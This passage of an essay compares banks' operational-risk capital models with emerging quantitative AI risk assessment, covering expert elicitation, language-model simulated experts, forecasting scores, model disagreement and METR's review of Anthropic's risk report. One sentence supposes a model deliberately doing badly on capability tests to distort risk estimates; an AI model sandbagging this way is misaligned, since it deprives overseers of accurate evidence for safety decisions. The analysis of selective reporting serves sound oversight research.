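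Recent events can push the estimate the other way. Most of the banks in the Basel Committee's survey revisited their scenarios after a major loss. That is sensible, but a group that meets a few weeks after a scandal will probably rate a repeat as more likely than the same group would a year later. Because the biases can raise or lower an estimate, a modeller can't remove them with a fixed correction.

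Long experience doesn't help much with very rare losses. A manager who has spent 20 years at one bank has an 82% chance of never having seen a once-in-100-years loss and a 95% chance of never having seen a once-in-400-years loss. A manager who has seen neither has almost no basis for telling the two frequencies apart, yet the capital figure depends on such distinctions. If the workshop had expected a rogue trader once in 40 years instead of once in 20, the one-in-1,000-year loss from that scenario would have been about €700 million instead of €1.06 billion.

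Bayesian methods for combining expert opinions with data don't solve the problem of biased opinions. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (2009) assumes in its model that expert opinions are unbiased. It says that perhaps only the regulator could recognise a bias, because only the regulator sees the whole market.

Like Ames and colleagues, practitioners still valued the workshops apart from the numbers they produced. *Fighting the cognitive biases that undermine scenario analysis* calls the technique a handy tool for risk management, and *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009) says it gives business units a reason to improve their controls.

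### How AI studies question their experts

SaferAI's researchers use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the material alone and writes down an estimate with reasons. The group then discusses the estimates, especially those that differ most. Each expert then privately submits a second estimate, and the researchers combine these mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, since the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. The private first round makes it harder for a senior participant to determine everyone else's estimate.

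The experts also say how confident they are in their plausible ranges, so the modeller can compare experts who mean different things by "plausible". Suppose one expert is 70% sure that between 10 and 20 criminal groups will carry out an attack. If the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, their 90% range is about 7 to 23.

Murray and colleagues also describe giving participants simple calibration exercises and forecasting advice in their methodology paper. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, probe the participants' reasoning in the discussion. All this takes time. For the ransomware scenario in the cyber study, each expert had to supply 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part.

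The answers suggest the procedure helped some experts more than others. Experts who took disagreement seriously would give wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. Murray and colleagues checked whether they did, and found a correlation that ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure a third the size of the baseline, which they seem to have overlooked. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. None of this measures accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

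### Two groups, two answers

An earlier pilot shows in more detail how discussion affects experts' estimates. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company succeeds at one step, developing and deploying malware. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%. Then they presented five hacking puzzles from Cybench in order of difficulty and asked, for each, what the chance would be if that were the hardest puzzle the criminals' AI could solve.

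They invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two who had misread it. The experts worked in two separate groups, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. These are the final estimates for the first three:

| Puzzle (time of fastest human team) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% |
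| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| Unbreakable (123 minutes) | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |

The experts' estimates of the criminals' chance of success ranged from 40% to 65% with help from an AI system that could solve the whole benchmark. These estimates are 15 to 40 percentage points higher than the chance without AI.

Group A thought that an AI system that could solve hard puzzles would help many criminals a lot, because their technical skills are limited. Group B thought that puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals would know how to use the AI well.

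Discussion clearly helped in one case. An expert in group B first answered 75% for the easiest puzzle, then 30% after talking to the others. Discussion also narrowed the range of group A's answers to the second puzzle from 35–55% to 35–45%. But it barely changed the gap between the two groups' averages on that puzzle, which were 43% and 27% before and 42% and 28% after. On the fourth puzzle, one member of group A moved from 40% to 55% after colleagues had answered 55% and 60%. The numbers don't show whether a good argument persuaded that member or they simply followed the others.

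A bigger panel would help less than it seems to. If the experts' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ experts has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, nine experts provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had 272 experts, who at the same correlation would provide as much as 2.0. The pilot's two groups disagreed about how benchmark results relate to real attacks, and adding experts can't settle that. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring the steps of an attack more directly, for example with uplift studies.

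### Would a reviewer notice a wrong number?

Murray and colleagues tested their review process by planting errors. They took 12 estimated probabilities for a ransomware attack without AI and changed three of them, along with the written reasons for those three. They then sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to the three they had changed.

| Step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's comment |
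|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; maybe 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for attackers |

The reviewer correctly said whether each of the three altered estimates was too high or too low, which is encouraging because guessing would achieve this only one time in eight. But he was the only reviewer, and the researchers had warned him that some values might be false. They published his comments on only those three estimates, so we don't know whether he also objected to the nine that hadn't been altered. His comment that one estimate was "a little high" was also mild, given that it had been raised from 50% to 85%.

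The test also covered the easier half of the problem. Security professionals have seen how ordinary ransomware attacks go, so they may notice when a baseline is false, but nobody has comparable experience of attacks by criminals using an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

### Language models as experts

Expert panels take a lot of time and labor. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note that a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, used several hundred experts over several years. SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine cyber scenarios, so it used a language model to play five invented specialists.

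SaferAI tested whether its simulated experts could predict how long a puzzle would take humans, gave higher risks for AI that could solve harder puzzles, responded sensibly to stronger attackers or defenders, and gave answers similar to those of human experts. The simulated experts passed, although in the last test they closely matched only one of two human groups. In the later cyber study, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. They also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, which contradicts the premise of the question.

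The first three tests show that the answers are coherent, but a badly wrong estimator could also give coherent answers. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested language models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, missed by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for using the average of the other scores. But the experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark the largest miss came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is the same problem as estimating the risk of a new frontier model.

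Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 percentage points of group A's on average, while the two human groups' estimates were 16.6 points apart. SaferAI's own estimator had tended to agree with the more cautious humans. Language models can therefore agree with either side, depending on the model and the prompts, so their agreement is weak evidence that a human group is right.

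Giving the model different personas adds little variety. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated part of the cyber study, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after they saw a summary of each other's views. The same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4. Five simulated experts on one model are closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel, and their agreement makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

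Asking AI systems to rate the risk of AI is also partly circular. The models have learned from much the same reports and papers that human experts read, so a mistaken belief common in that literature will turn up in both sets of estimates. A model also has little information about systems newer than its training data. GPT-5.1's knowledge cutoff, for example, was September 2024. And if a developer used its own model to estimate that model's dangers, a model that deliberately did badly on capability tests could distort the risk estimate as well. Using another company's model would reduce this last problem but not the first two.

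One advantage of the approach is that anyone can rerun it, whereas a human panel that had misread a question would be hard to reconvene. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts gave oddly low figures for ransom payments. Lorenz and Fritz read their reasoning and found that most had multiplied the typical payment of $550,000 by the 30% chance that a victim pays, when the question was only about the size of the payment. With a clearer question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median.

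### Giving more weight to better experts

SaferAI gives every human expert equal weight. The main alternative is to test the experts. In the "classical model" that Roger Cooke set out in 1991, experts answer the questions of interest along with seed questions whose answers the analyst already knows. Nuclear-safety researchers applied the model in the 1990s to questions such as how a radioactive plume spreads. Experiments with harmless tracers supplied the known answers.

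For each question an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With $n$ seed questions, the analyst compares those shares, $p_i$, with the actual shares, $s_i$, using

$$2n\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

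Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, the numbers of true answers in the four bins are 0, 5, 4 and 1, which gives a score of 0.68. For the second, they are 2, 3, 3 and 2, which gives a score of 0.10. Four true answers fell outside the second expert's stated ranges, when only one was expected to. The analyst then multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, since a very wide range is likely to contain the truth but is uninformative. If the two experts are equally informative, the first gets 87% of the weight. If the second is twice as informative, the first still gets 77%.

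Ten questions are a small test, though. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of missing at most one question and therefore looking well calibrated. The weighting also doesn't always change the result much. In a 2019 study of melting ice sheets that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, the performance-weighted median for 2050 under high warming was close to the equally weighted one.

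The method depends on the seed questions. Questions about a tracer experiment can test experts on radioactive plumes because both involve the same physics. For AI catastrophes, an analyst needs questions that someone can answer soon and that require the same knowledge as questions about the catastrophes.

### Scoring experts on near-term questions

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament about existential risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall.

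Both had underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The subject experts therefore deserved more weight on AI progress, even though the groups performed equally overall. But the three benchmarks rose together because language models improved, so they are closer to one independent test than to three.

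The same error affects estimates of catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. In a memo on the study, the institute says the experts were underestimating what existing models could do.

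The survey's conditional questions make it possible to separate judgements about when AI will reach a capability from judgements about how much that capability would raise the chance of an epidemic. A test can settle the first kind within months, but a year without an epidemic provides almost no evidence about the second, just as a decade without a major loss provides little evidence about a bank's 99.9% figure.

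Some questions lie between the two. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions of uplift studies' results in advance, which would test how well experts can judge from a benchmark score how much a model would help an attacker. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked 67 forecasters about attacks on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel forecast cybercrime losses, smaller AI accidents and a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. An analyst could give more weight to the catastrophe forecasts of panelists who were more accurate about the losses and smaller accidents. This would make most sense for cyberattacks, where large and small incidents share many steps, and least for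 the loss of control over an AI system.

Near-term events would have to be very informative to settle the largest disagreements about AI risk. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The sceptics put it at 0.12%, or about 1 to 830, so the two groups' odds differed by a factor of roughly 200. Suppose the two sides found a near-term event that was twice as likely if the concerned group was right, and it happened. By Bayes' theorem, the sceptics should double their odds, to about 1 to 415. It would take nearly eight independent events of that kind to bring them to the concerned group's position, or about 29 if each event were only 1.2 times as likely.

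## Would two modellers get the same answer?

*AMA diversity surprises experts* reported almost no consensus among banks when the Basel Committee first surveyed their AMA models in 2006. Basel II had deliberately left the choice of method to the banks, and the Committee expected their methods to converge over time.

By 2008, when the Basel Committee questioned 42 banks, they had converged mainly on the Poisson distribution for frequency, a choice that barely affects capital. They still disagreed about choices that matter much more:

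| Choice | What the banks did |
|---|---|
| Number of risk cells | 19 banks used 20 or fewer, 12 used 21 to 100, and ten used more than 100 |
| Smallest loss recorded | Three recorded every loss, 24 had a threshold below €10,000, and nine had a higher one |
| Size of a loss | 12 counted it before any recoveries, 18 after recoveries other than insurance, and six after all recoveries |
| Severity curve | 13 fitted one curve to all losses, 12 joined one curve for ordinary losses to another for the tail, and eight modelled frequent small losses and rare large ones separately |
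| Dependence between cells | Six of seven Japanese banks did not model it, compared with two of 20 European banks |
| Share of capital from scenarios | At the middle half of the banks that used scenarios directly, between 33% and 84% |

Some of these differences change the data before any modelling starts. Suppose a fraud costs a bank €50 million, and the bank recovers €30 million from the fraudster and €10 million from its insurer. Depending on the bank's definition, the loss in its model is €50 million, €20 million or €10 million. Banks also differed on when they entered a lawsuit in the model, and supervisors noticed that some banks capped the size of the losses or scenarios they used. A cap directly limits the tail of the loss distribution, which determines most of the capital.

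### Different risks or different models?

Two banks should hold different amounts of capital if one is riskier than the other, but it is hard to tell how much of a difference in their capital comes from risk.

In the Basel Committee's 2008 data exercise, operational-risk capital at AMA banks was typically 10.8% of gross income, and the middle half of banks fell between 8.4% and 13.8%. For a bank with a gross income of €10 billion, that range runs from €840 million to €1.38 billion. But the Committee had not adjusted for differences in the banks' businesses or controls, and it said that some variation was to be expected. The banks' scenarios are just as hard to interpret. Their estimates of the loss from unauthorised trading ran from €1 million to €1.2 billion, but the banks also varied enormously in size.

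If several imaginary modellers are given the same bank, any difference between their answers comes from modelling alone. The example bank, with ten lognormal losses a year, needs about €1.8 billion of capital if one modeller treats all its losses as a single cell. A second modeller sorts the same losses into ten cells with one loss a year each, keeps the same severity curve, and adds up the cells' capital figures, as the Basel rules required by default. Each cell needs about €370 million, so the bank needs about €3.7 billion.

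A third modeller keeps the single cell but replaces the top tenth of the lognormal curve with a generalised Pareto tail. The two curves agree at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of loss size but diverge beyond that, and the single-loss approximation now gives €4.6 billion. Ten years of records would contain about one loss above the 99th percentile, so the bank can't tell from its data which modeller is right.

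The Committee suspected that real banks differed for similar reasons. It wrote that the number of cells might reflect modellers' preferences as much as any difference in risk, and that banks with similar risks could hold different amounts of capital. The survey could not show how often this happened, because every bank was modelling a different business.

### The same portfolio at 17 banks

For market risk, supervisors could test different banks' models on the same risk. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes an exercise in which 17 banks in nine countries ran their own models on the same imaginary trading positions for two weeks in June 2013. Supervisors then visited six of the banks to find out why the results differed.

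For a diversified portfolio of simpler products, the implied capital ranged from €8.6 million to €18.5 million, with a standard deviation of 24% of the mean. When the portfolio also included complex products, it ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, so the highest figure was about three times the lowest. The standard deviation was 26% of the mean.

Part of such a spread can come from supervisors, who multiply each bank's model output by a factor of at least three. In the previous year's exercise, setting every factor to three cut the standard deviation from 31% of the mean to 23%. In 2013, doing the same made little difference because supervisors' factors had moved closer together.

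The Committee also recalculated one of the main risk measures with the same length of historical data and the same methods for scaling up to a longer period and reading off the percentile. This removed about a third of the spread. The rest came from differences in the profits and losses that the banks calculated for the same positions on the same past days.

Two of the findings bear on operational risk. When banks re-ran their model of losses from defaults and downgrades at the 99% level instead of 99.9%, their results varied about as much as before. An extreme quantile therefore doesn't always cause disagreement by itself, although it did between the first and third imaginary modellers, whose curves separated only in the far tail. The other finding is that a "standardised" charge for complex credit products varied more between banks than any of the modelled charges for those products, because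 its formula took the banks' own estimates of default as inputs.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared 32 banks' credit-risk assessments of the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk but disagreed on how risky each one was. At some outlying banks, the difference was enough to turn a capital ratio of 10% into 8% or 12%. The Committee also concluded from data on more than 100 banks that most of the variation in their risk weights came from differences in the assets they held, although differences in practice had a material effect.

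The Committee's 2016 statements against the AMA included no such breakdown. An exercise for operational risk would also have been harder to run. A supervisor can give modellers a trading portfolio as a list of positions, but a bank's exposure to rogue traders depends on its staff, systems and controls. The nearest equivalent would be a file with a loss history, audit findings and a description of the business, and modellers would disagree about how to interpret it before they fitted any curves.

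### Could regulators have standardised the models?

After the trading exercises, the Committee proposed to keep most market-risk models but to fix several of their settings, such as the period of data used. Peters and colleagues wanted similar treatment for operational risk. They pointed out that practice in market and credit risk had gradually converged, and that operational risk was a younger field. The trading exercises give this argument some support, since results from the newest type of model varied much less in 2013 than a year earlier.

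Under the plan, every bank would have used the same cells and one flexible family of severity curves. Fixed cells would have removed the gap between the first two imaginary modellers. A common family of curves would have helped less, because a flexible family includes curves with both light and heavy tails, and each bank would still have had to choose between them using its own data. A bank with 1,000 usable losses would have had an average of only 18 in each cell. The plan also kept scenarios, and banks would have continued to disagree about those unless supervisors had fixed the scenarios' weight as well.

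Cohen, another researcher, proposed a single loss-distribution model for all banks that used only internal data. This would have ended disagreements about scenarios and about other banks' losses. But two identical banks using the model would still have got different answers, because their losses would have differed by chance. Two banks like the example bank would each have about 100 losses after ten years from which to estimate capital. Even if both correctly assumed a lognormal curve, the higher estimate would be at least about twice the lower one in half of all such pairs. The model would also have missed the risk of a rogue trader at any bank that had never caught one.

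So standardising the method would have made it easier to see why two banks' figures differed, but it would not have made the figures close. Regulators could have brought them closer by also fixing the shape of the tail. With $\sigma$ set at 2.5 for every bank, the typical gap between the two identical banks falls from a factor of two to about 1.3. But the regulator would then be choosing the most important number in the model, and the banks' models would be close to a standard formula.

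### What AI modellers don't yet agree on

AI risk modellers are at an earlier stage than the banks were in 2008. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology is changing so fast. It warns that separate efforts to improve practice may duplicate one another or conflict.

Modellers disagree first about which kind of diagram to draw. Jackson and colleagues list fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and other structures, and report no consensus on which suits which risk. The results also come in different units. A regulator might receive a figure of $164 million in expected annual harm from one developer, a 20% chance of an intolerable rise in fraud from a second, and a probability band of one in 1,000 to one in 100 from a third. The regulator could not tell from those figures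 which system was the most dangerous. Bank supervisors never had this problem, because every AMA model had to estimate the same quantile of yearly losses in money.

There is also no agreed set of scenarios. A team that chose a different set of nine could reach a different total from SaferAI's, even if it agreed with all of SaferAI's estimates.

Modellers of cyberattacks can at least use the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to give the steps the same names. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control. Without one, two teams may both give a probability for "acquiring the pathogen" when one means only buying a sample and the other also includes growing it.

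Using the same model structure wouldn't be enough to make two modellers agree. SaferAI's human and simulated experts filled in the same ransomware model using the same benchmarks and still gave very different answers.

### When is disagreement useful?

The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe increasingly agreed that the field should expect several models and treat the variety as a strength. Different questions may need different models, and comparing models with different assumptions shows which assumptions matter. People who worked on SaferAI's method, the Bayesian network and the banded estimates helped write the paper, so they had some reason to welcome variety, but bank supervisors took a similar view. The Basel Committee wrote in 2013 that some diversity among trading models was desirable, because banks that all modelled risk in the same way could make the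 financial system less stable.

Jackson and colleagues compare the idea to climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting, where researchers combine several models into an ensemble. One method is Bayesian model averaging:

$$\Pr[\text{event}] = \sum_k w_k \Pr[\text{event} \mid M_k]$$

Here $M_k$ is one of the models, and its weight $w_k$ is the probability that it is the right one, given how well it has predicted so far.

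Combining models works for weather because forecasters can weight each model by how well it has predicted past outcomes. Suppose one model gives a 20% chance of rain every day and another gives 40%, and it rains on 20 of the next 100 days. If the days are independent, a forecaster who began with equal weights should favour the first model by more than 9,000 to one.

Suppose one AI risk model puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 a year and another puts it at one in 100. With equal weights, the average is about one in 198. After ten years without a catastrophe, the weight on the second model falls only from 50% to 48%, and the average becomes one in 208. The combined estimate still depends almost entirely on the weights somebody chose at the start.

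Agreement between models is also less reassuring when they rely on the same evidence. Two teams that use the same benchmarks, read the same reports and consult the same few experts can make the same mistake even if they structure their models differently.

An ensemble is still useful for learning about a risk. If one model puts the harm at $100 million and another at $1 billion, and the gap disappears when both assume the same number of attackers, researchers know to measure the number of attackers next. If the same safeguard comes out best in several models with different structures, a developer has better grounds for choosing it than any one model could provide.

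This variation becomes a problem when a law sets one limit and each developer uses its own model. Suppose the limit is $200 million of expected harm a year, and two developers' systems each have a true expected harm of $164 million. If modelling teams' estimates varied as much as the banks' did for the portfolio with complex products, about one team in five would put such a system over the limit. If 90% of estimates fell within a factor of four of the true figure, which seems more realistic for AI, about two in five would. The two developers would then get opposite verdicts nearly half the time, even if neither had picked its model to get a low answer.

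A regulator could avoid this by running the same ensemble on every developer's system. It would also have to choose which result to compare with the limit. Jackson and colleagues suggest that thresholds may need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates.

### A test with one AI system and several teams

Researchers could measure the disagreement as bank supervisors did. An organiser would give several teams access to the same AI system, test results and written scenario, such as ransomware attacks on mid-sized manufacturers over one year. Each team would estimate the expected damage in dollars and the probability that the actual damage exceeds a stated amount, without seeing the others' work.

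In the first round, the teams would choose their own structures, evidence and experts. In the second, they would all use the same breakdown of the attack and the same estimate of the damage without AI. In the third, the organiser would also give every team the same expert answers. How much the spread in results fell from one round to the next would show how much of the disagreement came from each source, much as the Basel Committee traced a third of the spread in one measure to three settings.

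The teams should also assess a second AI system and a few possible safeguards. Like the banks that assessed the same borrowers, they might agree on how to rank the risks but not on how large they are. Their models could then help a developer choose between safeguards, but a dollar limit would still depend on whose model the regulator accepted.

Nine teams would be enough for the test. The standard error of the measured spread would then be roughly a quarter of the spread, small enough to distinguish a typical disagreement of 30% from one of a factor of four. The test would measure only how closely the teams agree, so to check accuracy the organiser could add a past year without AI assistance for which there are reasonable damage figures. Recruiting may be the hardest part, since few of the cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached agreed to take part in its study. If several teams consulted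 the same experts, their estimates would look closer than independent ones.

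## What happens when firms model the risk they are regulated on?

Under the AMA, a bank whose model produced a lower figure needed less capital. For the earlier example bank, lowering $\sigma$ from 2.5 to 2.2 cuts the requirement from €1.8 billion to €580 million, and ten years of records aren't enough to tell which value is right. Choosing 2.2 would free €1.2 billion of capital, enough to support another €15 billion of risk-weighted assets. The modellers could reach the lower figure without lying, by looking hard for mistakes whenever the figure came out high and stopping when it came out low.

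Modellers with nothing to gain also disagree, but some of their estimates should be too high and others too low, whereas an incentive biases estimates in one direction.

There is little direct evidence that banks understated operational risk in this way. The Basel Committee did not explain the capital shortfalls it reported in 2016, and sampling error alone could have produced them. Loans are easier to study because borrowers default often enough for researchers to compare a bank's predictions with what happened.

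### What banks did with their loan models

Basel II let banks estimate each borrower's probability of default and fed the estimate into a formula that set how much capital the bank had to hold against the loan. Under the formula's standard assumptions, a €100 million loan to a company with a 2% annual probability of default requires about €9.2 million of capital. If the bank reports 1% instead, it needs €7.4 million, a fifth less.

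In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied individual loans in Germany, where banks moved to this approach in stages. This let them compare loans under the new rules with loans still under the old ones. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. The understatement was larger at banks that had more to gain from it. The models were introduced shortly before a financial crisis, which could have caused honest underestimates but doesn't easily explain that pattern.

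Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrowers. They used syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower together and so should all report roughly the same chance of default. Banks with less capital reported lower chances. The pattern remained after they allowed for permanent differences between banks, so it wasn't just that some banks always had more optimistic models. At the level of a whole portfolio, the gaps in default probability were up to one percentage point.

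They also found that the estimates from banks with little capital explained the interest rates on the loans less well. Those estimates seem to have left out information that lenders used to set the rates.

Trading models show a similar pattern. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its trading losses exceeded the risk figure it reported more often in the next quarter.

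None of these studies measures operational risk, but the comparison is worrying because Plosser and Santos found the greatest bias for large, risky and opaque loans, where an outsider would have the most trouble proving an estimate wrong. A bank's exposure to rogue traders is more opaque than almost any loan. But supervisors knew this, and in the United States they gave banks much less room for judgement.

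### Why better controls earned nothing

US supervisors distrusted expert judgement in the statistics as well as in scenarios and control factors. Ames and colleagues describe American models as "hard-wired to data", with few expert overrides even in curve fitting. This made the capital figure harder to manipulate but less stable, because one new loss could change it greatly and nobody could overrule the result. Ames and colleagues doubted that supervisors would accept a more stable method if it meant that capital no longer rose automatically after large losses in the industry.

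Suppose the example bank loses €1 billion to a rogue trader, then stops its traders from settling trades. The loss adds about €1.4 billion to its capital requirement. In the United States, that change would not reduce the requirement, even if the bank's experts now expected a rogue trader half as often.

As of 2015, Ames and colleagues knew of no American bank that had obtained any of the capital reduction that Basel II allowed for insurance. Several large European banks had obtained some, but none came near the 20% limit. The difficulty was partly practical, because insurers write policies around their own categories of cover, which don't match the Basel event types, and a bank had to show that a policy would pay out once its exclusions applied.

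The loan studies suggest that supervisors were right to be suspicious, and Ames and colleagues themselves call the American view "not unreasonable". But the one-way rule created a bad incentive. If a workshop can only raise the requirement, the bank does best when the workshop finds nothing. A manager who suspects that traders can get around the checks has a reason not to say so, and the supervisor loses the early warning that scenarios were supposed to provide.

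### The cost of checking

Supervisors had to understand a model before they approved it. One person spending an hour on each of the 9,687 scenarios in the Basel Committee's 2008 exercise would need more than five years of full-time work, and scenarios were only one of the four inputs. Supervisors also had to judge the risk cells, the severity curves, the treatment of other banks' losses and the links between cells, and a bank could revise any of them.

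The bank's modellers had an advantage over the supervisor because they had built the model and worked only on that one. A supervisor might notice that a bank had switched to a curve with a lighter tail, but would then have to show that the old curve was better, usually with data that fitted both. The formula that replaced the AMA needs only the bank's accounts and a list of its losses. Banks and supervisors can still disagree about which losses belong on the list, but those disputes are easier to settle than disputes about the tail of a curve.

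Behn and colleagues found that model-based regulation also benefited large banks at the expense of smaller ones. A likely reason is that building an approved model costs about the same for a small bank as for a large one, while the large bank saves capital on many more loans. A rule that required AI developers to build elaborate risk models could likewise favour large developers over small ones.

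### A developer's stake in its own estimate

No law yet makes the release of an AI model depend on the developer's risk estimate, but the developer's own safety framework may require more safeguards or a delay if the estimate crosses a threshold. Some regulatory proposals would make the estimate a condition of sale.

AI developers would be more tempted to underestimate their risk than banks were. A bank had some reason to want an accurate figure because it paid for its operational losses, at least until its capital ran out. An AI developer would pay only what courts or customers made it pay.

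A developer can also get a low figure by building several models in good faith and reporting only the lowest result. Suppose the legal limit is $200 million of expected harm a year and the true figure for a system is $400 million. If 90% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the truth, a single model chosen in advance would put the system under the limit about one time in five. If the developer built five independent models and submitted the one with the lowest result, the system would pass about two times in three, and a regulator who saw only that model would find nothing wrong with it.

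Outsiders are poorly placed to notice when an AI developer's risk estimate is biased, because the developer holds the best evidence. That evidence includes how its unreleased models perform, how its staff use them and which tests it abandoned. Bank supervisors at least had a legal right to inspect the evidence banks held.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The fullest recent test of outside review took place at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI is speeding up AI research there. A speed-up isn't itself a harm, but Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning sign because a company whose models improve very quickly has less time to find out whether they are safe.

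In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, finding that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the problem was a survey about use of the model, which had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse and poorly framed. The survey had the same weaknesses as a bank's scenario workshop, including respondents who found it hard to give calibrated answers.

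In its public report that August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and said its models did not meet the threshold for additional safeguards, according to Webull. It also lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording with the private version that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

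In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

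The published statement was not false, and Anthropic had some grounds for the wording because it believed its estimate was probably too high. But the statement left out the company's own doubt. When an estimate is this uncertain and this close to a threshold, a firm can report being on the side that suits it without inventing anything, as the example bank could by choosing 2.2.

On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic (November 2026) said in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. It is unclear whether METR's work prompted the change.

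### Most of the evidence stayed private

On the same day as the review, METR published its own, broader study. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. This estimate measures how fast the models improve, whereas the August figure measured how much AI speeds up the research. Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

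Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could "accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, but broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the redactions "a trade-off" that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

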